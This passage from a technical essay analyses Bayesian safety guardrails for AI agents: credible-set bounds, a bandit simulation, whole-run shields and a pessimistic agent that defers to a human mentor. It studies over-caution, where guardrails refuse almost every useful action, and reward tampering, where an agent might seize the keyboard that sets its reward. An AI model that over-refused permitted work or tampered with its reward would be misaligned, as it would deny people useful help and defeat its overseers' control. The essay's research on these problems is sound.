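Suppose again that C is true and its posterior has fallen to 0.05. By Ville's inequality, W rises from 3 to 20 with probability at most 3/20, so in at least 85 percent of runs the posterior never falls this low. But once W is at 20, it only has to rise to 30 for the posterior to reach 0.033, and the inequality allows that with probability up to two thirds. The two limits multiply to 10 percent, which is the limit for a rise from 3 to 30. In the example, a single negative blood test, which has probability one half under C, is enough to take the posterior below 0.033, to 0.029.

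So a guardrail with a 90 percent guarantee may already be in one of the unlucky runs, and we can't tell from the guarantee alone. A Bayesian who trusts the priors would add that C probably isn't true, since its posterior is 5 percent. That is a fair point about how likely C is, but Proposition 4.2 is useful for safety because it holds for each possible true model separately, including those the data currently disfavour.

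### Whether the limit could be better

Remark B.2 in the paper shows that, in general, one cannot prove that the true model's posterior stays well above δ times its prior. The counterexample uses two models. The true model gives the first observation a probability δ of being 1, and its rival predicts a 1 with certainty. After that, both models predict fair coin tosses.

With probability δ, the first observation is a 1. The true model's posterior then becomes

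δ × p / (δ × p + 1 − p)

where p is its prior, and it stays there for good because the later data can't tell the models apart. For δ = 0.1 and p = 0.01 this is 0.00101, against a guaranteed minimum of 0.001. By choosing p small enough, one can bring the two as close together as one likes.

The same example shows that the product rule from Proposition 3.3 can fail permanently without independence. If the true model's harm probability is 0.60 and its rival's is 0.01, the products after an initial 1 are about 0.0006 and 0.01, so the estimate is 1 percent at every later step.

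Most real cases will be less severe, because rival models usually keep making predictions that the data can contradict. Still, *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* calls Ville's inequality "quite tight" in practice. Some of the slack comes from *overshoot*, where the process jumps past the level instead of landing on it. For example, W overshoots the level of 30 when the negative test takes it from 20 to 34.2.

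### A weak bound that always holds

Proposition 4.2 yields a bound on harm almost immediately. As long as the true model's posterior is at least δ × π_0(i*), dividing by that minimum instead of by the posterior itself can only make a fraction larger:

h_t(i*) = π_t(i*) × h_t(i*) / π_t(i*) ≤ π_t(i*) × h_t(i*) / (δ × π_0(i*))

Nobody knows which model is i*, but its product of posterior and harm can't exceed the largest product on the list. Proposition 4.3 is therefore:

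h_t(i*) ≤ max_i [π_t(i) × h_t(i)] / (δ × π_0(i*))

The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ, at all times and for all actions. The paper uses a supremum, which extends the idea of a maximum to infinite sets. In the example, the bound is 0.030/0.0333 = 0.90, compared with C's harm probability of 0.60.

This bound is nearly useless as a filter. If the data eventually raise A's posterior to 1 and the action has a 1 percent chance of harm, the weak bound is still 0.01/0.0333 = 30 percent, and the guardrail still refuses. More evidence can't lower the bound, because the prior and the failure allowance fix the divisor. With a prior of one in a thousand, the divisor would be 0.0001 and the bound on the same action would be 100, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the bound may go far above 1.

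### The credible set

A better bound excludes the implausible models and uses the highest harm probability among the rest, without dividing it by anything. This requires an exact definition of which models to keep. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) introduced one for a system that imitates a human demonstrator, where the models are hypotheses about how the demonstrator chooses actions. The oracle paper applies that definition to world models.

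Rank the models from the highest posterior to the lowest, breaking ties in any way. For a credibility level α between 0 and 1, the model in place n belongs to the credible set if

π_t(model n) ≥ α × [π_t(model 1) + π_t(model 2) + … + π_t(model n)]

So a model's posterior has to be at least a fraction α of the total for itself and everything ranked above it.

| Model | Posterior | Running total | Posterior ÷ total | In the set at α = 0.1 | In the set at α = 0.03 |
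|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.00 | yes | yes |
| B | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.26 | yes | yes |
| C | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.05 | no | yes |

At α = 0.1 the worst credible harm is B's 0.02, and at α = 0.03 it is C's 0.60. A smaller α gives a larger set and a more cautious guardrail.

Although simpler, a plain cutoff at α could leave the set empty. If a thousand models each have a posterior of 0.1 percent, none passes a cutoff of 3 percent. Under the ranking rule, the top model always qualifies because its ratio is 1. In this example, the model ranked nth has a ratio of 1/n, so the first 33 are in the set. Which 33 those are depends only on how the builder breaks ties.

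The set is also finite even when the list of models is infinite. The nth model's posterior is no higher than any of the n − 1 above it, so its share of the running total is at most 1/n, and it can't be in the set if n is greater than 1/α. At α = 0.03, the guardrail never has to compare more than 33 models. However, Bengio and colleagues warn that approximating this set is much harder than approximating the posterior alone.

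### The bound from the credible set

The main result requires α to be small enough:

α < δ × π_0(i*)

Under this condition, Proposition 4.4 states that the true model is in the credible set at every time with probability at least 1 − δ. By Proposition 4.2, with at least that probability, the true model's posterior always stays at or above δ × π_0(i*), and therefore above α. Any model whose posterior is at least α belongs to the set, because the running total on the right-hand side of the definition never exceeds 1.

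If the true model is in the set, the highest harm probability in the set is at least as high as the true one. This gives Proposition 4.5:

With probability at least 1 − δ, h_t(i*) ≤ max of h_t(i) over the credible set, at every time t and for every action.

The bound can fail only if the true model drops out of the set, which depends on the data and not on which action the planner proposes. If the true model is in the set, the bound holds for every possible action at once, so proposing a million actions doesn't increase the probability that the bound fails.

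In the example, δ = 0.1 and the prior is 1/3, so α must be below 0.033. That allows α = 0.03 but not α = 0.1. Cohen and colleagues' version of the theorem starts from α and bounds the probability that the true model stays in the set forever, which is at least 1 − α/π_0(i*). This bound is 91 percent for α = 0.03 and only 70 percent for α = 0.1.

All the estimates can now be compared with the 5 percent threshold. Bengio and colleagues use three of these rules as guardrails in their simulation: the average, the product rule and the worst credible harm.

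| Estimate | Value | Decision at 5% | Guarantee that it is at least the true harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior average harm | 0.042 | admit | none |
| Product rule (3.3) | 0.60 | reject | independent data and distinct models, after an unknown time N |
| Weak bound (4.3), δ = 0.1 | 0.90 | reject | at all times, with probability at least 90% |
| Worst credible harm, α = 0.1 | 0.02 | admit | at all times, with probability at least 70% |
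| Worst credible harm, α = 0.03 | 0.60 | reject | at all times, with probability at least 91% |

The worst credible harm at α = 0.1 is less than half the posterior average because the credible set leaves out C, which contributes 0.030 of the average's 0.042. A guardrail that uses the worst case can therefore be less cautious than one that uses the average if α is too large.

The setting α = 0.03 is not safe in every run either. If the next blood test is negative, C's posterior falls to 0.029, so C leaves the set and the worst credible harm drops from 0.60 to 0.02. The guardrail would then allow an action that it blocked one patient earlier. That is the right decision if A or B is true, but if C is true, it is one of the failures that the theorem limits to at most 9 percent of runs.

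### Comparing each model with its own prior

The condition on α depends on the prior of the true model, π_0(i*). The builder knows every model's prior but not which model is true, so in general the builder can't check the condition. This may matter a lot when the priors are unequal, but it makes no difference when they are equal, because π_0(i*) is then 1/3 whichever model is true.

A related method avoids the problem. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement*, keep model i as long as

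π_0(i) / π_t(i) < 1/δ

so that a model leaves the set when its posterior has fallen to δ times its own prior. (They write α where this formula has δ.) The proof is again Ville's inequality, applied to the ratio of prior to posterior for the true model. This ratio is W_t divided by its starting value, so it starts at 1 and reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ. The builder never has to put a number on the true model's prior, which only has to be above zero.

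One example applies the method to an urn with 650 green and 350 red balls, where each possible number of green balls is one model. In this example, 61 draws are enough to conclude with 95 percent confidence that most of the balls are green. The conclusion is valid even though the observer checks the result after every draw and stops as soon as it is clear. A badly wrong prior makes the confidence set wider, but the set remains valid.

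For a short list, the own-prior rule looks better than a single α. Suppose A, B and C had priors of 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01. To cover C with δ = 0.1, a single α must be below 0.001, which also keeps A in the set until its posterior falls to about 0.001. The own-prior rule removes A at 0.06, B at 0.039 and C at 0.001. Both rules give the same 90 percent guarantee, but the own-prior rule removes poorly supported models sooner, so the worst credible harm is never higher and is sometimes lower.

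Waudby-Smith and Ramdas also show that a model may stay out permanently once it has left. The same reasoning works for the credible set. In the runs where the guarantee holds, the true model is never out, so the guardrail can discard every model that has ever dropped out. This tightens the bound without making the guarantee less likely to hold, but it also makes errors permanent. If C is true and one negative test removes it, later positive tests can't bring it back as they normally would, so the guardrail never goes back to rejecting the dangerous action.

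On an infinite list the comparison is less favourable to the own-prior rule. Priors on such a list become arbitrarily small, so no single α covers every model. The own-prior rule covers them all, but it does so by keeping every hypothesis that hasn't lost nine tenths of its initial weight, however small that weight was. A very long program that reproduces a good model's predictions and then adds a catastrophe after the next action has lost no weight, because no observation has contradicted it. Such programs exist for practically any action, and they would push the worst credible harm close to 100 percent. The credible set excludes them because their posteriors are tiny. It would also exclude the true model if that model were just as long, so a builder who uses α has to decide how small a prior the true model might have.

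## Setting the credibility level and the rejection threshold

A builder has to choose three numbers before running the guardrail: the failure allowance δ, the credibility level α and the rejection threshold C. Lowering any of them makes the guardrail more cautious, but the downsides are very different.

The failure allowance counts once per run, while the rejection threshold counts again at every action. If the guardrail admits n actions, the probability of any harm during the run is at most

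δ + 1 − (1 − C)ⁿ

The δ term covers runs in which the true model drops out of the set. The rest of the limit covers bad luck, since an action with a correctly estimated 1 percent risk still causes harm one time in a hundred. With δ = 0.01, C = 0.001 and ten actions, the limit is about 2 percent. It holds only if α is below δ times the prior of the true model, even though α doesn't appear in the formula.

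### What a small prior costs

With 1,024 equally likely models and δ = 0.05, α must be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005, so all 1,024 models are in the credible set before any data arrive. Later, when one model has nearly all the posterior probability, another model leaves the set only if the data are more than 20,000 times as probable under the leading model.

Under a description-length prior, a program 100 bits long, about the length of a thirteen-character password, has a prior probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰. If that program is the true model and δ = 0.01, α has to be below about 8 × 10⁻³³. This bound is so small almost entirely because of the prior. Cutting δ from 0.05 to 0.01 makes it only five times smaller.

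The last column below shows how many bits a model can trail the leader by before it leaves the set, assuming the leader has nearly all the posterior probability. The middle row is for a 26-bit program that only refers to a published theory.

| Prior of the true model | δ | α must be below | A model leaves when it trails by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1,024 | 0.05 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 14.3 bits |
| 2⁻²⁶ | 0.01 | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 32.6 bits |
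| 2⁻¹⁰⁰ | 0.01 | 8 × 10⁻³³ | 106.6 bits |

A set this inclusive can contain alarmist models, which copy a good model and add a catastrophe. Suppose a copy of the leading model in a drug trial adds the clause "any patient who takes more than 40 milligrams dies", and no patient has taken that much. Both models fit the data equally well, so the copy's only disadvantage is the length of the clause. In the bottom row of the table, the set can include copies with clauses up to 106 bits long, which is longer than the entire true model.

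There are about 8 × 10³¹ different strings of 106 bits, enough to single out almost any action. So for nearly every new action, some model in the set predicts a 100 percent probability of harm, and the guardrail rejects the action. Raising the threshold C from 1 percent to 10 percent doesn't change this.

A builder can choose a larger α, but the guarantee then covers only true models with a prior above α/δ. If α is one in a million and δ is 0.01, the prior must be above one in 10,000, which means a program of at most 13 bits, too short for most of science. Shortening the description of the true model would help more than raising α, which is a good reason to let programs refer to published theories, as Bengio suggests. But 32 bits can still encode about four billion alarmist clauses.

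### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails in a simulated *bandit*, a standard test problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among actions, called arms, and has to learn their rewards. An arm's reward is one point for each of its features on a hidden list, plus normally distributed noise with a variance of one. The candidate models are the 1,024 possible lists. At the start of each episode, the program randomly draws a new list and new features for all ten arms, and the agent sees only the features.

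If a payout exceeds a fixed level, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. This level is the mean reward of the best arm, averaged over random episodes, or about 4.1. The most rewarding arms are therefore the most dangerous, which imitates a company whose profits conflict with safety. An episode also ends after 25 steps or if the guardrail rejects all ten arms.

The agent follows a *Boltzmann policy*, which usually picks arms with a high expected reward but sometimes tries others. At the temperature of 2 used here, an arm with an expected reward two points higher than another's is about 2.7 times as likely to be picked. The researchers compared four guardrails over 10,000 episodes at several rejection thresholds. One of them uses the harm probability under the true model, which would be unknown in practice, to show what a guardrail could do if the world model were certain.

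| Guardrail | Deaths | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating (true harm probability) | near zero at small C, high at C = 0.1 | generally above the posterior average |
| Posterior average harm | zero at small C, frequent at larger C | generally below the cheating guardrail |
| Worst credible harm, α near 1 | frequent | rises with the extra risk, then starts to fall at C = 0.1 |
| Worst credible harm, middling α | close to the posterior average, sometimes higher | close to the posterior average, sometimes lower |
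| Worst credible harm, α near 0 | low | low |
| Product rule | low | low |

With α near 1, the guardrail rarely rejects anything. The agent earns more for a while, but at C = 0.1 it dies so early in so many episodes that the total reward starts to drop. At low α, the product rule was about as conservative as the worst credible harm, although neither of its assumptions holds here. The agent's choices depend on earlier results, and the models aren't always distinct. For instance, if two features occur on the same arms, swapping their entries in the hidden list changes no reward.

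With α near 0, the guardrail rejected almost everything, even at the larger thresholds, because the credible set at the first step of an episode includes the list on which all ten features count. Under that list, an arm with three features has more than a 10 percent chance of exploding, so at C = 0.1 only arms with two features or fewer can pass on that step, while the average arm has five. In about 57 percent of episodes, none of the ten arms qualifies, and the episode ends before the agent has learned anything. The posterior average admits arms with up to four features on the first step, so it blocks all ten arms in only about 1 percent of episodes.

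If the episode continues, the set shrinks slowly. For example, if two lists differ in one entry and α is just under 0.00005, as the theorem requires for δ = 0.05, ruling out the wrong list takes about 20 payouts from arms with the disputed feature. Only half the arms have it, so an agent choosing at random would need about 40 steps, but the episode lasts 25. Meanwhile, the wrong list can easily get an arm blocked. An arm whose mean reward is two points below the explosion level explodes 2 percent of the time, but under a list that wrongly counts one more of its features, the probability would be 16 percent.

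At middling values of α, the posterior average did about as well as the worst credible harm, and sometimes better. A likely reason is that the simulation draws the hidden list from the same uniform distribution that the agent uses as its prior. This makes the posterior average perfectly calibrated: the bandit explodes in 5 percent of the cases where the estimated risk is 5 percent. No other estimate from the same data predicts explosions better on average. We have no reason to expect such a good prior in a deployed system. The experiment therefore favours the average and is weak evidence about how the rules compare when the prior is wrong.

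The credible set is also small at moderate values of α. At α = 0.1, the set on the first step contains only ten of the 1,024 models, which the tie-break selects arbitrarily. The highest harm probability among those ten can easily be lower than the true harm probability.

### How often the estimate was high enough

In a second test, Bengio and colleagues let an agent choose arms uniformly at random for 10,000 episodes, with no rejections and no deaths. They counted how often the worst credible harm overestimated the true probability of harm. The theorem guarantees a frequency of at least 1 − 1,024α, which is 95 percent at α ≈ 0.00005 and falls to zero at α ≈ 0.001, above which the theorem guarantees nothing. At the larger values of α, the measured frequency was well above the guarantee.

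At large α, the estimate was usually too low for actions with a true harm probability of 50 percent, where errors matter most. The high overall frequency came from the less dangerous actions. For example, if 95 of 100 actions are nearly harmless and the other five are dangerous, an estimate that is high enough for all of the 95 but too low for all five still has a success rate of 95 percent.

The pattern is probably regression to the mean. An arm with a 50 percent chance of exploding has an unusually high reward, and most lists that are plausible after a few observations predict a reward closer to average. A small credible set may contain no list that gives the arm its full reward. The problem would be worse than the test suggests for a planner that seeks high rewards, because it would choose such arms more often than a random agent does.

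### Risk over a whole run

The cheating guardrail used the true model, and its agent still died often at C = 0.1. Bengio and colleagues explain in a footnote that the limit applies to each action separately, so an agent may take 25 actions that each have a 10 percent chance of causing harm. The chance of at least one harm is then 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 93 percent.

Much smaller thresholds have the same problem in a system that acts often. A million actions with a one-in-a-million risk each give a 63 percent chance of at least one harm. To keep the total under 1 percent, C would have to be about one in a hundred million. These figures assume that every action's risk is at the threshold, and most actions would probably be safer. But the guardrail doesn't require any margin below the threshold, and in the bandit a higher reward means a higher risk.

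In their 2026 paper on a trained predictor, Bengio and colleagues limit how much answering can raise the log-odds of harm compared with abstaining. They set one limit for each answer and another for the whole deployment, because small increases can add up. If each of a hundred answers raises the log-odds of the same harm by 0.05, the total increase is 5, which multiplies the odds by about 148.

Research on *shields* deals with whole runs more directly. A shield checks each action against a *Markov decision process*, a model in which each action leads from one state to the next with known probabilities. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) studies shields that keep the probability of ever reaching a bad state below a limit. Many earlier probabilistic shields only compared each action with the safest one available at that step, which gives no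 guarantee for the whole run.

One of their examples has three steps, the last of which carries an unavoidable 10 percent risk. On each of the first two, the agent can choose a safe action or one with a 10 percent risk. The total risk is 10 percent if it plays safe both times, 19 percent with one risky action and 27.1 percent with two. Under a limit of 20 percent, the agent may take either risky action but not both. To allow this, the shield needs a record of what the agent did on the first step.

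Memory alone doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a fair coin sends the agent to one of two rooms, each with a safe action and an action that is certain to cause harm, and the limit for the run is 50 percent. An agent that would take the harmful action in only one room is within the limit, but one that would take it in both is certain to cause harm. When an agent tries to take the harmful action in the room it enters, a shield can't distinguish between these two cases, because the difference depends on what the agent would have done in the other room. Heck and colleagues use this example to prove that, in general, no shield can make every agent safe without interfering with some that are already safe.

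A shield therefore has to assume something about the branches it doesn't observe. An optimistic shield assumes the agent would have acted as safely as possible there, so it can fail to block unsafe agents. A pessimistic shield assumes the worst and is safe, but it was too conservative in the experiments. Heck and colleagues also build shields that start with only the safest actions and add others as long as the whole run stays within the limit. In the coin example, such a shield allows the harmful action in one room and blocks it in the other.

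The shield has to make that allocation before the run. If it starts by blocking both harmful actions and adds permissions during the run, it can permit the harmful action in whichever room the agent enters, because that permission considered alone carries only a 50 percent risk of harm. The agent then causes harm whichever way the coin lands.

One test is a drone delivery task in which the drone can crash into other drones. The agent ignores safety and, without a shield, has a 24 percent probability of reaching a bad state. The limit in this test is 20 percent.

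| Shield | Probability of a bad state | Share of actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Classical, safest actions only | 0% | 21% |
| Per-step comparison | 24% | 100% |
| Whole-run, built between episodes | 16% | 54% |
| Whole-run, built from logs beforehand | 20% | 66% |

The per-step shield blocked no actions and failed to meet the limit. The whole-run shields met the limit and allowed more than twice as many actions as the classical shield. This advantage was smaller with stricter limits. At a 5 percent limit, the shield built from logs allowed 26 percent of actions, compared with 21 percent for the classical shield.

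However, Heck and colleagues assume full knowledge of the decision process, which is exactly what the Bayesian guardrail has to do without.

The credible set does support a cruder limit on the whole run. The guardrail can add up the worst credible harm probability of every action it admits and refuse any action that would take the total above a budget B. The probability of any harm during the run is then at most δ + B, with the same condition on α as before. Unlike a fixed threshold, this lets the system reserve its budget for the few risky actions that are worth taking. It is still stricter than a shield that uses the true model. In the coin example, it would block the harmful action in both rooms, because once the agent is in a room, that action has a 100 percent probability of harm and the budget is only 50 percent.

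### Over-caution

The main practical objection to this method is that the guardrail may refuse almost everything. A guardrail that rejects every action never admits a harmful one, so the theorems don't rule out a useless guardrail. Refusing can also cause harm that the harm variable may leave out. In a cancer trial, refusing every dose prevents all toxic reactions but leaves the tumours untreated. People who depend on such a system would probably raise α or C until it allowed enough actions to be useful, but in the simulation the guarantee is already lost at any α above 0.001.

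Some over-blocking is unavoidable for agents that can run arbitrary programs. *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) proves that no algorithmic guardrail can block every program with a given non-trivial behaviour without also blocking some that lack it. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) reports that giving world-model predictions more influence over what a language-model agent may do does not always reduce harm and can reduce task completion.

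A guardrail that refuses most actions may still be acceptable if the system proposes many candidates and needs only one good one. A catastrophe may also be bad enough to justify many refusals. This reasoning holds as long as some useful actions get through. It fails when, for every new action, some world model in the credible set predicts harm, because the guardrail then also blocks the actions whose results would prove those predictions wrong.

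Bengio and colleagues accept the objection. They ask whether a guardrail can avoid underestimating harm without massively overestimating it, and whether one can bound how much its caution hampers the agent. They consider it plausible to use a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour. If a doctor gives a patient 50 milligrams and the patient survives, the model that predicted certain death above 40 milligrams drops to a posterior of zero, without the guardrail having to permit the risky dose. They offer this as a direction for research and don't prove a limit on over-caution for the credible-set guardrail.

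## Deferring to a human mentor when credible models disagree

In their 2020 paper, Cohen and Hutter give an idealised agent a mentor so that the agent can learn from actions it wouldn't risk itself. At every step, the agent either follows its own cautious plan or lets the mentor choose the next action.

This agent searches for actions itself, without a separate planner. Each world model predicts the observations and rewards that follow an action, with rewards between 0 and 1. The agent has no harm variable, and its designers don't have to define harm, because it avoids whatever a credible model predicts will end its reward.

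The mentor has to behave safely but doesn't have to judge proposals. Cohen and Hutter point out that a human who vets actions may fail to recognise a sequence that leads to disaster, even if they would never carry it out themselves. For example, a doctor who prescribes only standard drug combinations avoids thousands of lethal ones without being able to identify them.

### Planning for the worst credible model

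A *policy* is a rule that picks the next action given everything that has happened so far. Its *value* in a world model is the reward that the model predicts on average, with later rewards counting for less:

V = (1 − γ) × E[r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …]

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and the factor 1 − γ keeps the value between 0 and 1.

To form its credible set, the agent ranks the world models by posterior and adds them from the top until their total exceeds a share β. With posteriors of 70, 25 and 5 percent for models A, B and C, β = 0.9 gives a set of A and B, and β = 0.96 gives all three. The agent therefore becomes more cautious as β approaches 1, whereas with the later guardrail it becomes more cautious as α approaches 0. Any model with a posterior above 1 − β must be in the set, since the others total less than β. The set has no fixed maximum size. If a thousand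 models have 0.1 percent each, β = 0.99 gives a set of 991, while α = 0.01 allows at most 100.

The agent then finds the lowest value that any model in the set gives each policy, and chooses the policy for which this lowest value is highest. Suppose a patient is on a low dose, only three policies are possible, and the models value them as follows (the figures are invented):

| Policy | A (70%) | B (25%) | C (5%) | Worst case at β = 0.9 | Worst case at β = 0.96 |
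|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the dose | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 | **0.70** | 0.10 |
| Keep the dose | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 | **0.45** |
| Do what the doctor would do | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

At β = 0.9 the agent plans to raise the dose, and at β = 0.96 it plans to keep it.

The agent is pessimistic only in its choice of model. Within each model, it still averages over the possible outcomes. Some earlier learning systems assumed the worst possible outcome of every action. Cohen and Hutter cite 2003 experiments by Chris Gaskett in which such extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

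### The deferral rule

Before acting on its plan, the agent compares the plan with what the mentor might achieve. It uses three numbers:

- Y is the value of its own plan in the worst credible model, which is 0.45 in the table at β = 0.96.
- X is a sampled estimate for the mentor. The agent keeps a second list of candidate models that describe how the mentor chooses actions, and updates their weights only on steps when the mentor acts. It draws one mentor model and one world model at random, each with a probability equal to its posterior, and computes the value of that mentor's policy in that world.
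- Z is a positive random number, for instance uniform between 0 and 2.

The agent defers if X > Y + Z, or if Y = 0.

Suppose the agent already knows what the doctor would do, and β is 0.96. It draws model A 70 percent of the time. X is then 0.65, which is 0.20 more than Y, and the agent defers if Z is below 0.20, which has a probability of 10 percent. If it draws B, X is 0.60 and the chance of deferring is 7.5 percent. If it draws C, X is below Y and the agent doesn't defer. The overall chance of deferring at this step is about 9 percent. At β = 0.9, Y is 0.70, which is higher than any possible X, so the agent raises the dose without asking.

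In this example, the agent defers because the models assign different values to the doctor's policy. If all three assigned it a value of 0.65, the agent could adopt that policy itself, so Y would be at least 0.65 and the agent would gain nothing by asking.

The noise Z makes the chance of deferring depend on how much better the mentor seems. Without it, the agent would defer just as readily for an advantage of 0.001 as for one of 0.5, and it might never stop. But Z must have some chance of being arbitrarily small. If it were always above 0.1, an agent whose mentor was better by 0.05 would never defer and never learn that the mentor was better. Cohen and Hutter also require Z to exceed 1 some of the time. X can't be larger than 1, so on those steps, if Y is above zero, the agent follows its own plan and learns how good it is.

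Y is zero when every policy has some credible model that predicts no reward. The agent then always defers. Cohen and Hutter prove that Y is zero on only finitely many steps if the real rewards never fall below some positive minimum.

### Performance in the long run

If the true model and the mentor's real policy are both among the candidates, then with probability one, the value of the agent's own policy eventually matches or exceeds that of the mentor's policy, to within any given positive margin, and the probability of deferring goes to zero.

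The proof starts from the fact that each world model either comes to predict the same future as the true model, given how the agent behaves, or loses all its posterior weight. The models in the credible set therefore eventually predict the same consequences for whatever the agent regularly does, though their predictions may still differ for actions it never takes.

Suppose the mentor's policy stayed better than the agent's by some fixed margin. X would keep exceeding Y, and because Z can be arbitrarily small, the agent would keep deferring with a probability that doesn't shrink to zero. Sometimes it would defer for ten steps in a row, or a hundred, and the credible models would come to predict accurately what the mentor's policy leads to over that stretch. If the mentor's advantage came from those steps, the mentor's policy would have a higher worst-case value than the agent's plan, which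 is impossible because the agent picks the plan with the highest worst-case value. So the advantage would have to come from rewards more than ten steps ahead, more than a hundred steps ahead, and so on. Discounting rules this out because it makes distant rewards too small to sustain a fixed margin. At γ = 0.9, for example, rewards from the 45th step onwards make up less than 1 percent of the maximum value.

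Once the agent has caught up with the mentor, X rarely exceeds Y by much, so the probability that it exceeds Y + Z goes to zero. This doesn't limit the total number of deferrals. For example, if the probability falls as 1/t, the expected number of deferrals still grows without limit.

The comparison with the mentor also starts from the agent's current situation. If the agent has already ruined a patient's liver, the result compares it with a doctor who takes over the patient in that condition. The result also doesn't show how quickly the agent learns. Cohen and Hutter wanted finite bounds but knew of none for performance in environments this general. In such environments, there can be no limit on the total reward lost compared with the best possible policy, because some mistakes are irreversible and the agent can't know in advance which ones.

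### Respecting precedent

The main safety result concerns events that have never happened. An *event* here is any condition on the history up to and including the latest action, such as "the agent has just prescribed more than 40 milligrams". Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause such an event unless the mentor has caused it first.

Take the true model μ and an event E that has not yet happened. Let μ_E be a copy of μ that makes the same predictions until E happens and predicts zero reward forever afterwards. This is an alarmist model of exactly the kind that can make a guardrail refuse everything, and the safety theorem depends on it. Until E happens, no observation can tell μ and μ_E apart, so the ratio of their weights stays at its prior value. With w for the weights, as in the paper:

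w(μ_E | history) = c_E × w(μ | history), where c_E = w(μ_E) / w(μ)

Suppose the posterior of μ_E is above 1 − β, so μ_E is in the credible set. Any policy whose next action causes E then has a worst-case value of zero. If another policy has a worst-case value above zero, the agent prefers that one. If none does, Y is zero and the mentor chooses. Either way, the agent doesn't cause E.

The argument can fail only if the true model's posterior falls to (1 − β)/c_E or lower, because μ_E may then leave the set. By the reasoning behind Ville's inequality, the posterior ever falls to a fraction 1/k of its starting value with probability at most 1/k. Substituting the level (1 − β)/c_E gives the theorem:

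P(the agent is never the first to cause E) ≥ 1 − (1 − β) / (c_E × w(μ))

As an example, suppose the event adds 20 bits to the description of the true model, so that c_E is 2⁻²⁰ under a description-length prior, and the true model has a prior weight of 0.5. For a failure allowance of 1 percent, β has to satisfy

1 − β ≤ 0.01 × 2⁻²⁰ × 0.5 ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁹

The credible set must then cover 99.9999995 percent of the posterior.

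The same 1 percent covers every event with a c_E at least this large. The proof fails for all of them in the same runs, when the true model's posterior falls too low, so covering more events doesn't raise the total probability of failure. The designers therefore only need to know roughly how complex the worst catastrophes are, without listing them, and the theorem applies even to dangers that nobody has thought of.

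If the mentor causes E and the rewards continue, the data refute μ_E, and the agent may then cause E too.

One corollary defines E as the event that the agent has just done something the mentor would never do. If a program can check this condition with little enough computation, the probability that the agent ever takes such an action goes to zero as β approaches 1. But "never" here means with probability zero, and a human mentor probably has some tiny chance of doing almost anything.

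*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) applies the same kind of pessimism to models of the mentor. Its system maximises reward but is penalised for departing from an imitation of a trusted mentor. With an ordinary Bayesian imitation, the system can exploit actions that the mentor would never take but to which the imitation still assigns some probability. A pessimistic imitation excludes any action that a credible model of the mentor excludes, and the system asks for help when no acceptable action remains.

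### Tampering with the reward

Another corollary of the safety theorem is that, with the same probability as in the theorem, the agent's worst-case value is zero after any unprecedented event E, so the agent has no motive to cause E as a step towards reward.

This might matter for an agent that could seize control of its own reward. Cohen and Hutter imagine operators who type the reward on a keyboard. One world model predicts that the reward is whatever someone enters on the keyboard, and another that it reflects how satisfied the operators are. An ordinary Bayesian agent would benefit from taking over the keyboard to find out which model is right. A pessimistic agent that keeps both models assigns the takeover a value no higher than the satisfaction model predicts, which is presumably very low. The two models resemble the record model and the harm model, and here too the protection comes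 from keeping both. Cohen and Hutter present this argument as informal and don't claim to have settled the question.

### The price of the guarantee

The required β depends heavily on how long the descriptions are. All three rows below use a failure allowance of 1 percent.

| Extra bits to describe the event | Prior of the true model | 1 − β must be at most |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.5 | 5 × 10⁻⁹ |
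| 100 | 0.5 | 4 × 10⁻³³ |
| 20 | 2⁻¹⁰⁰ | 8 × 10⁻³⁹ |

Twenty bits is less than three characters of ordinary text, so the top row covers only very simple events, or events that the true model already makes easy to describe.

Cohen and Hutter expect the prior of the true model to be less of a problem than it looks. The mentor could choose the first N actions, and the agent could then start from the resulting posterior, which may give the true model a large weight. But data from the mentor can't distinguish the true model from rivals that differ from it only in situations the mentor avoids, as with the flat and cliff models in the dosing example.

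Such extreme values of β also weaken the case for using this agent instead of one that simply imitates the mentor. The theorems don't show that the agent will do much better than a human. Cohen and Hutter argue informally that it should, because an agent with β = 0.99 can use any pattern that the evidence makes more than 99 percent likely to be real, and people often miss such patterns. That seems plausible, but the safety argument uses a much higher β. In the worked example, the agent can rely only on patterns that are 99.9999995 percent likely to be real, and it's much less obvious that people miss many of those.

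The theorem also requires μ_E to be one of the candidates. Cohen and Hutter admit every world model that a program can run within some limit on time and memory, such as polynomial time, so checking for the event must take little enough computation that μ_E stays within the same limit. A program can easily check whether a dose exceeds 40 milligrams, but checking whether the dose will cause cancer in twenty years may require simulating the patient over that whole period. If no program within the limit can do that, the theorem gives no protection against that event. The theorem requires realizability as well, because the proof starts from a true model with positive weight.

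### Beneficial novelty

The theorem applies to any event that is simple enough, good or bad. It covers curing a disease for the first time as well as poisoning a city for the first time, because μ_E is constructed the same way for both.

The forum post *“How conservative” should the partial maximisers be?* illustrates the problem with the example of an AI that finds an unexpected red button connected to nuclear weapons. The button might start a launch or cancel one, and the right amount of conservatism depends on which. More generally, the post objects that nobody has a principled way to set β. The best value may differ between two possible worlds, and some values may be disastrous.

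The mentor provides a partial answer. Suppose the button cancels a launch that will end all reward very soon. The agent won't press the button, and all its other plans have a low value. If its models of the mentor predict that a human would press it, X will be much higher than Y. With a gap of 0.8 and Z uniform between 0 and 2, the agent has a 40 percent chance of deferring at each step, so the mentor will probably get control within a few steps. Whether that is soon enough depends on how long a step lasts and how quickly the mentor reacts.

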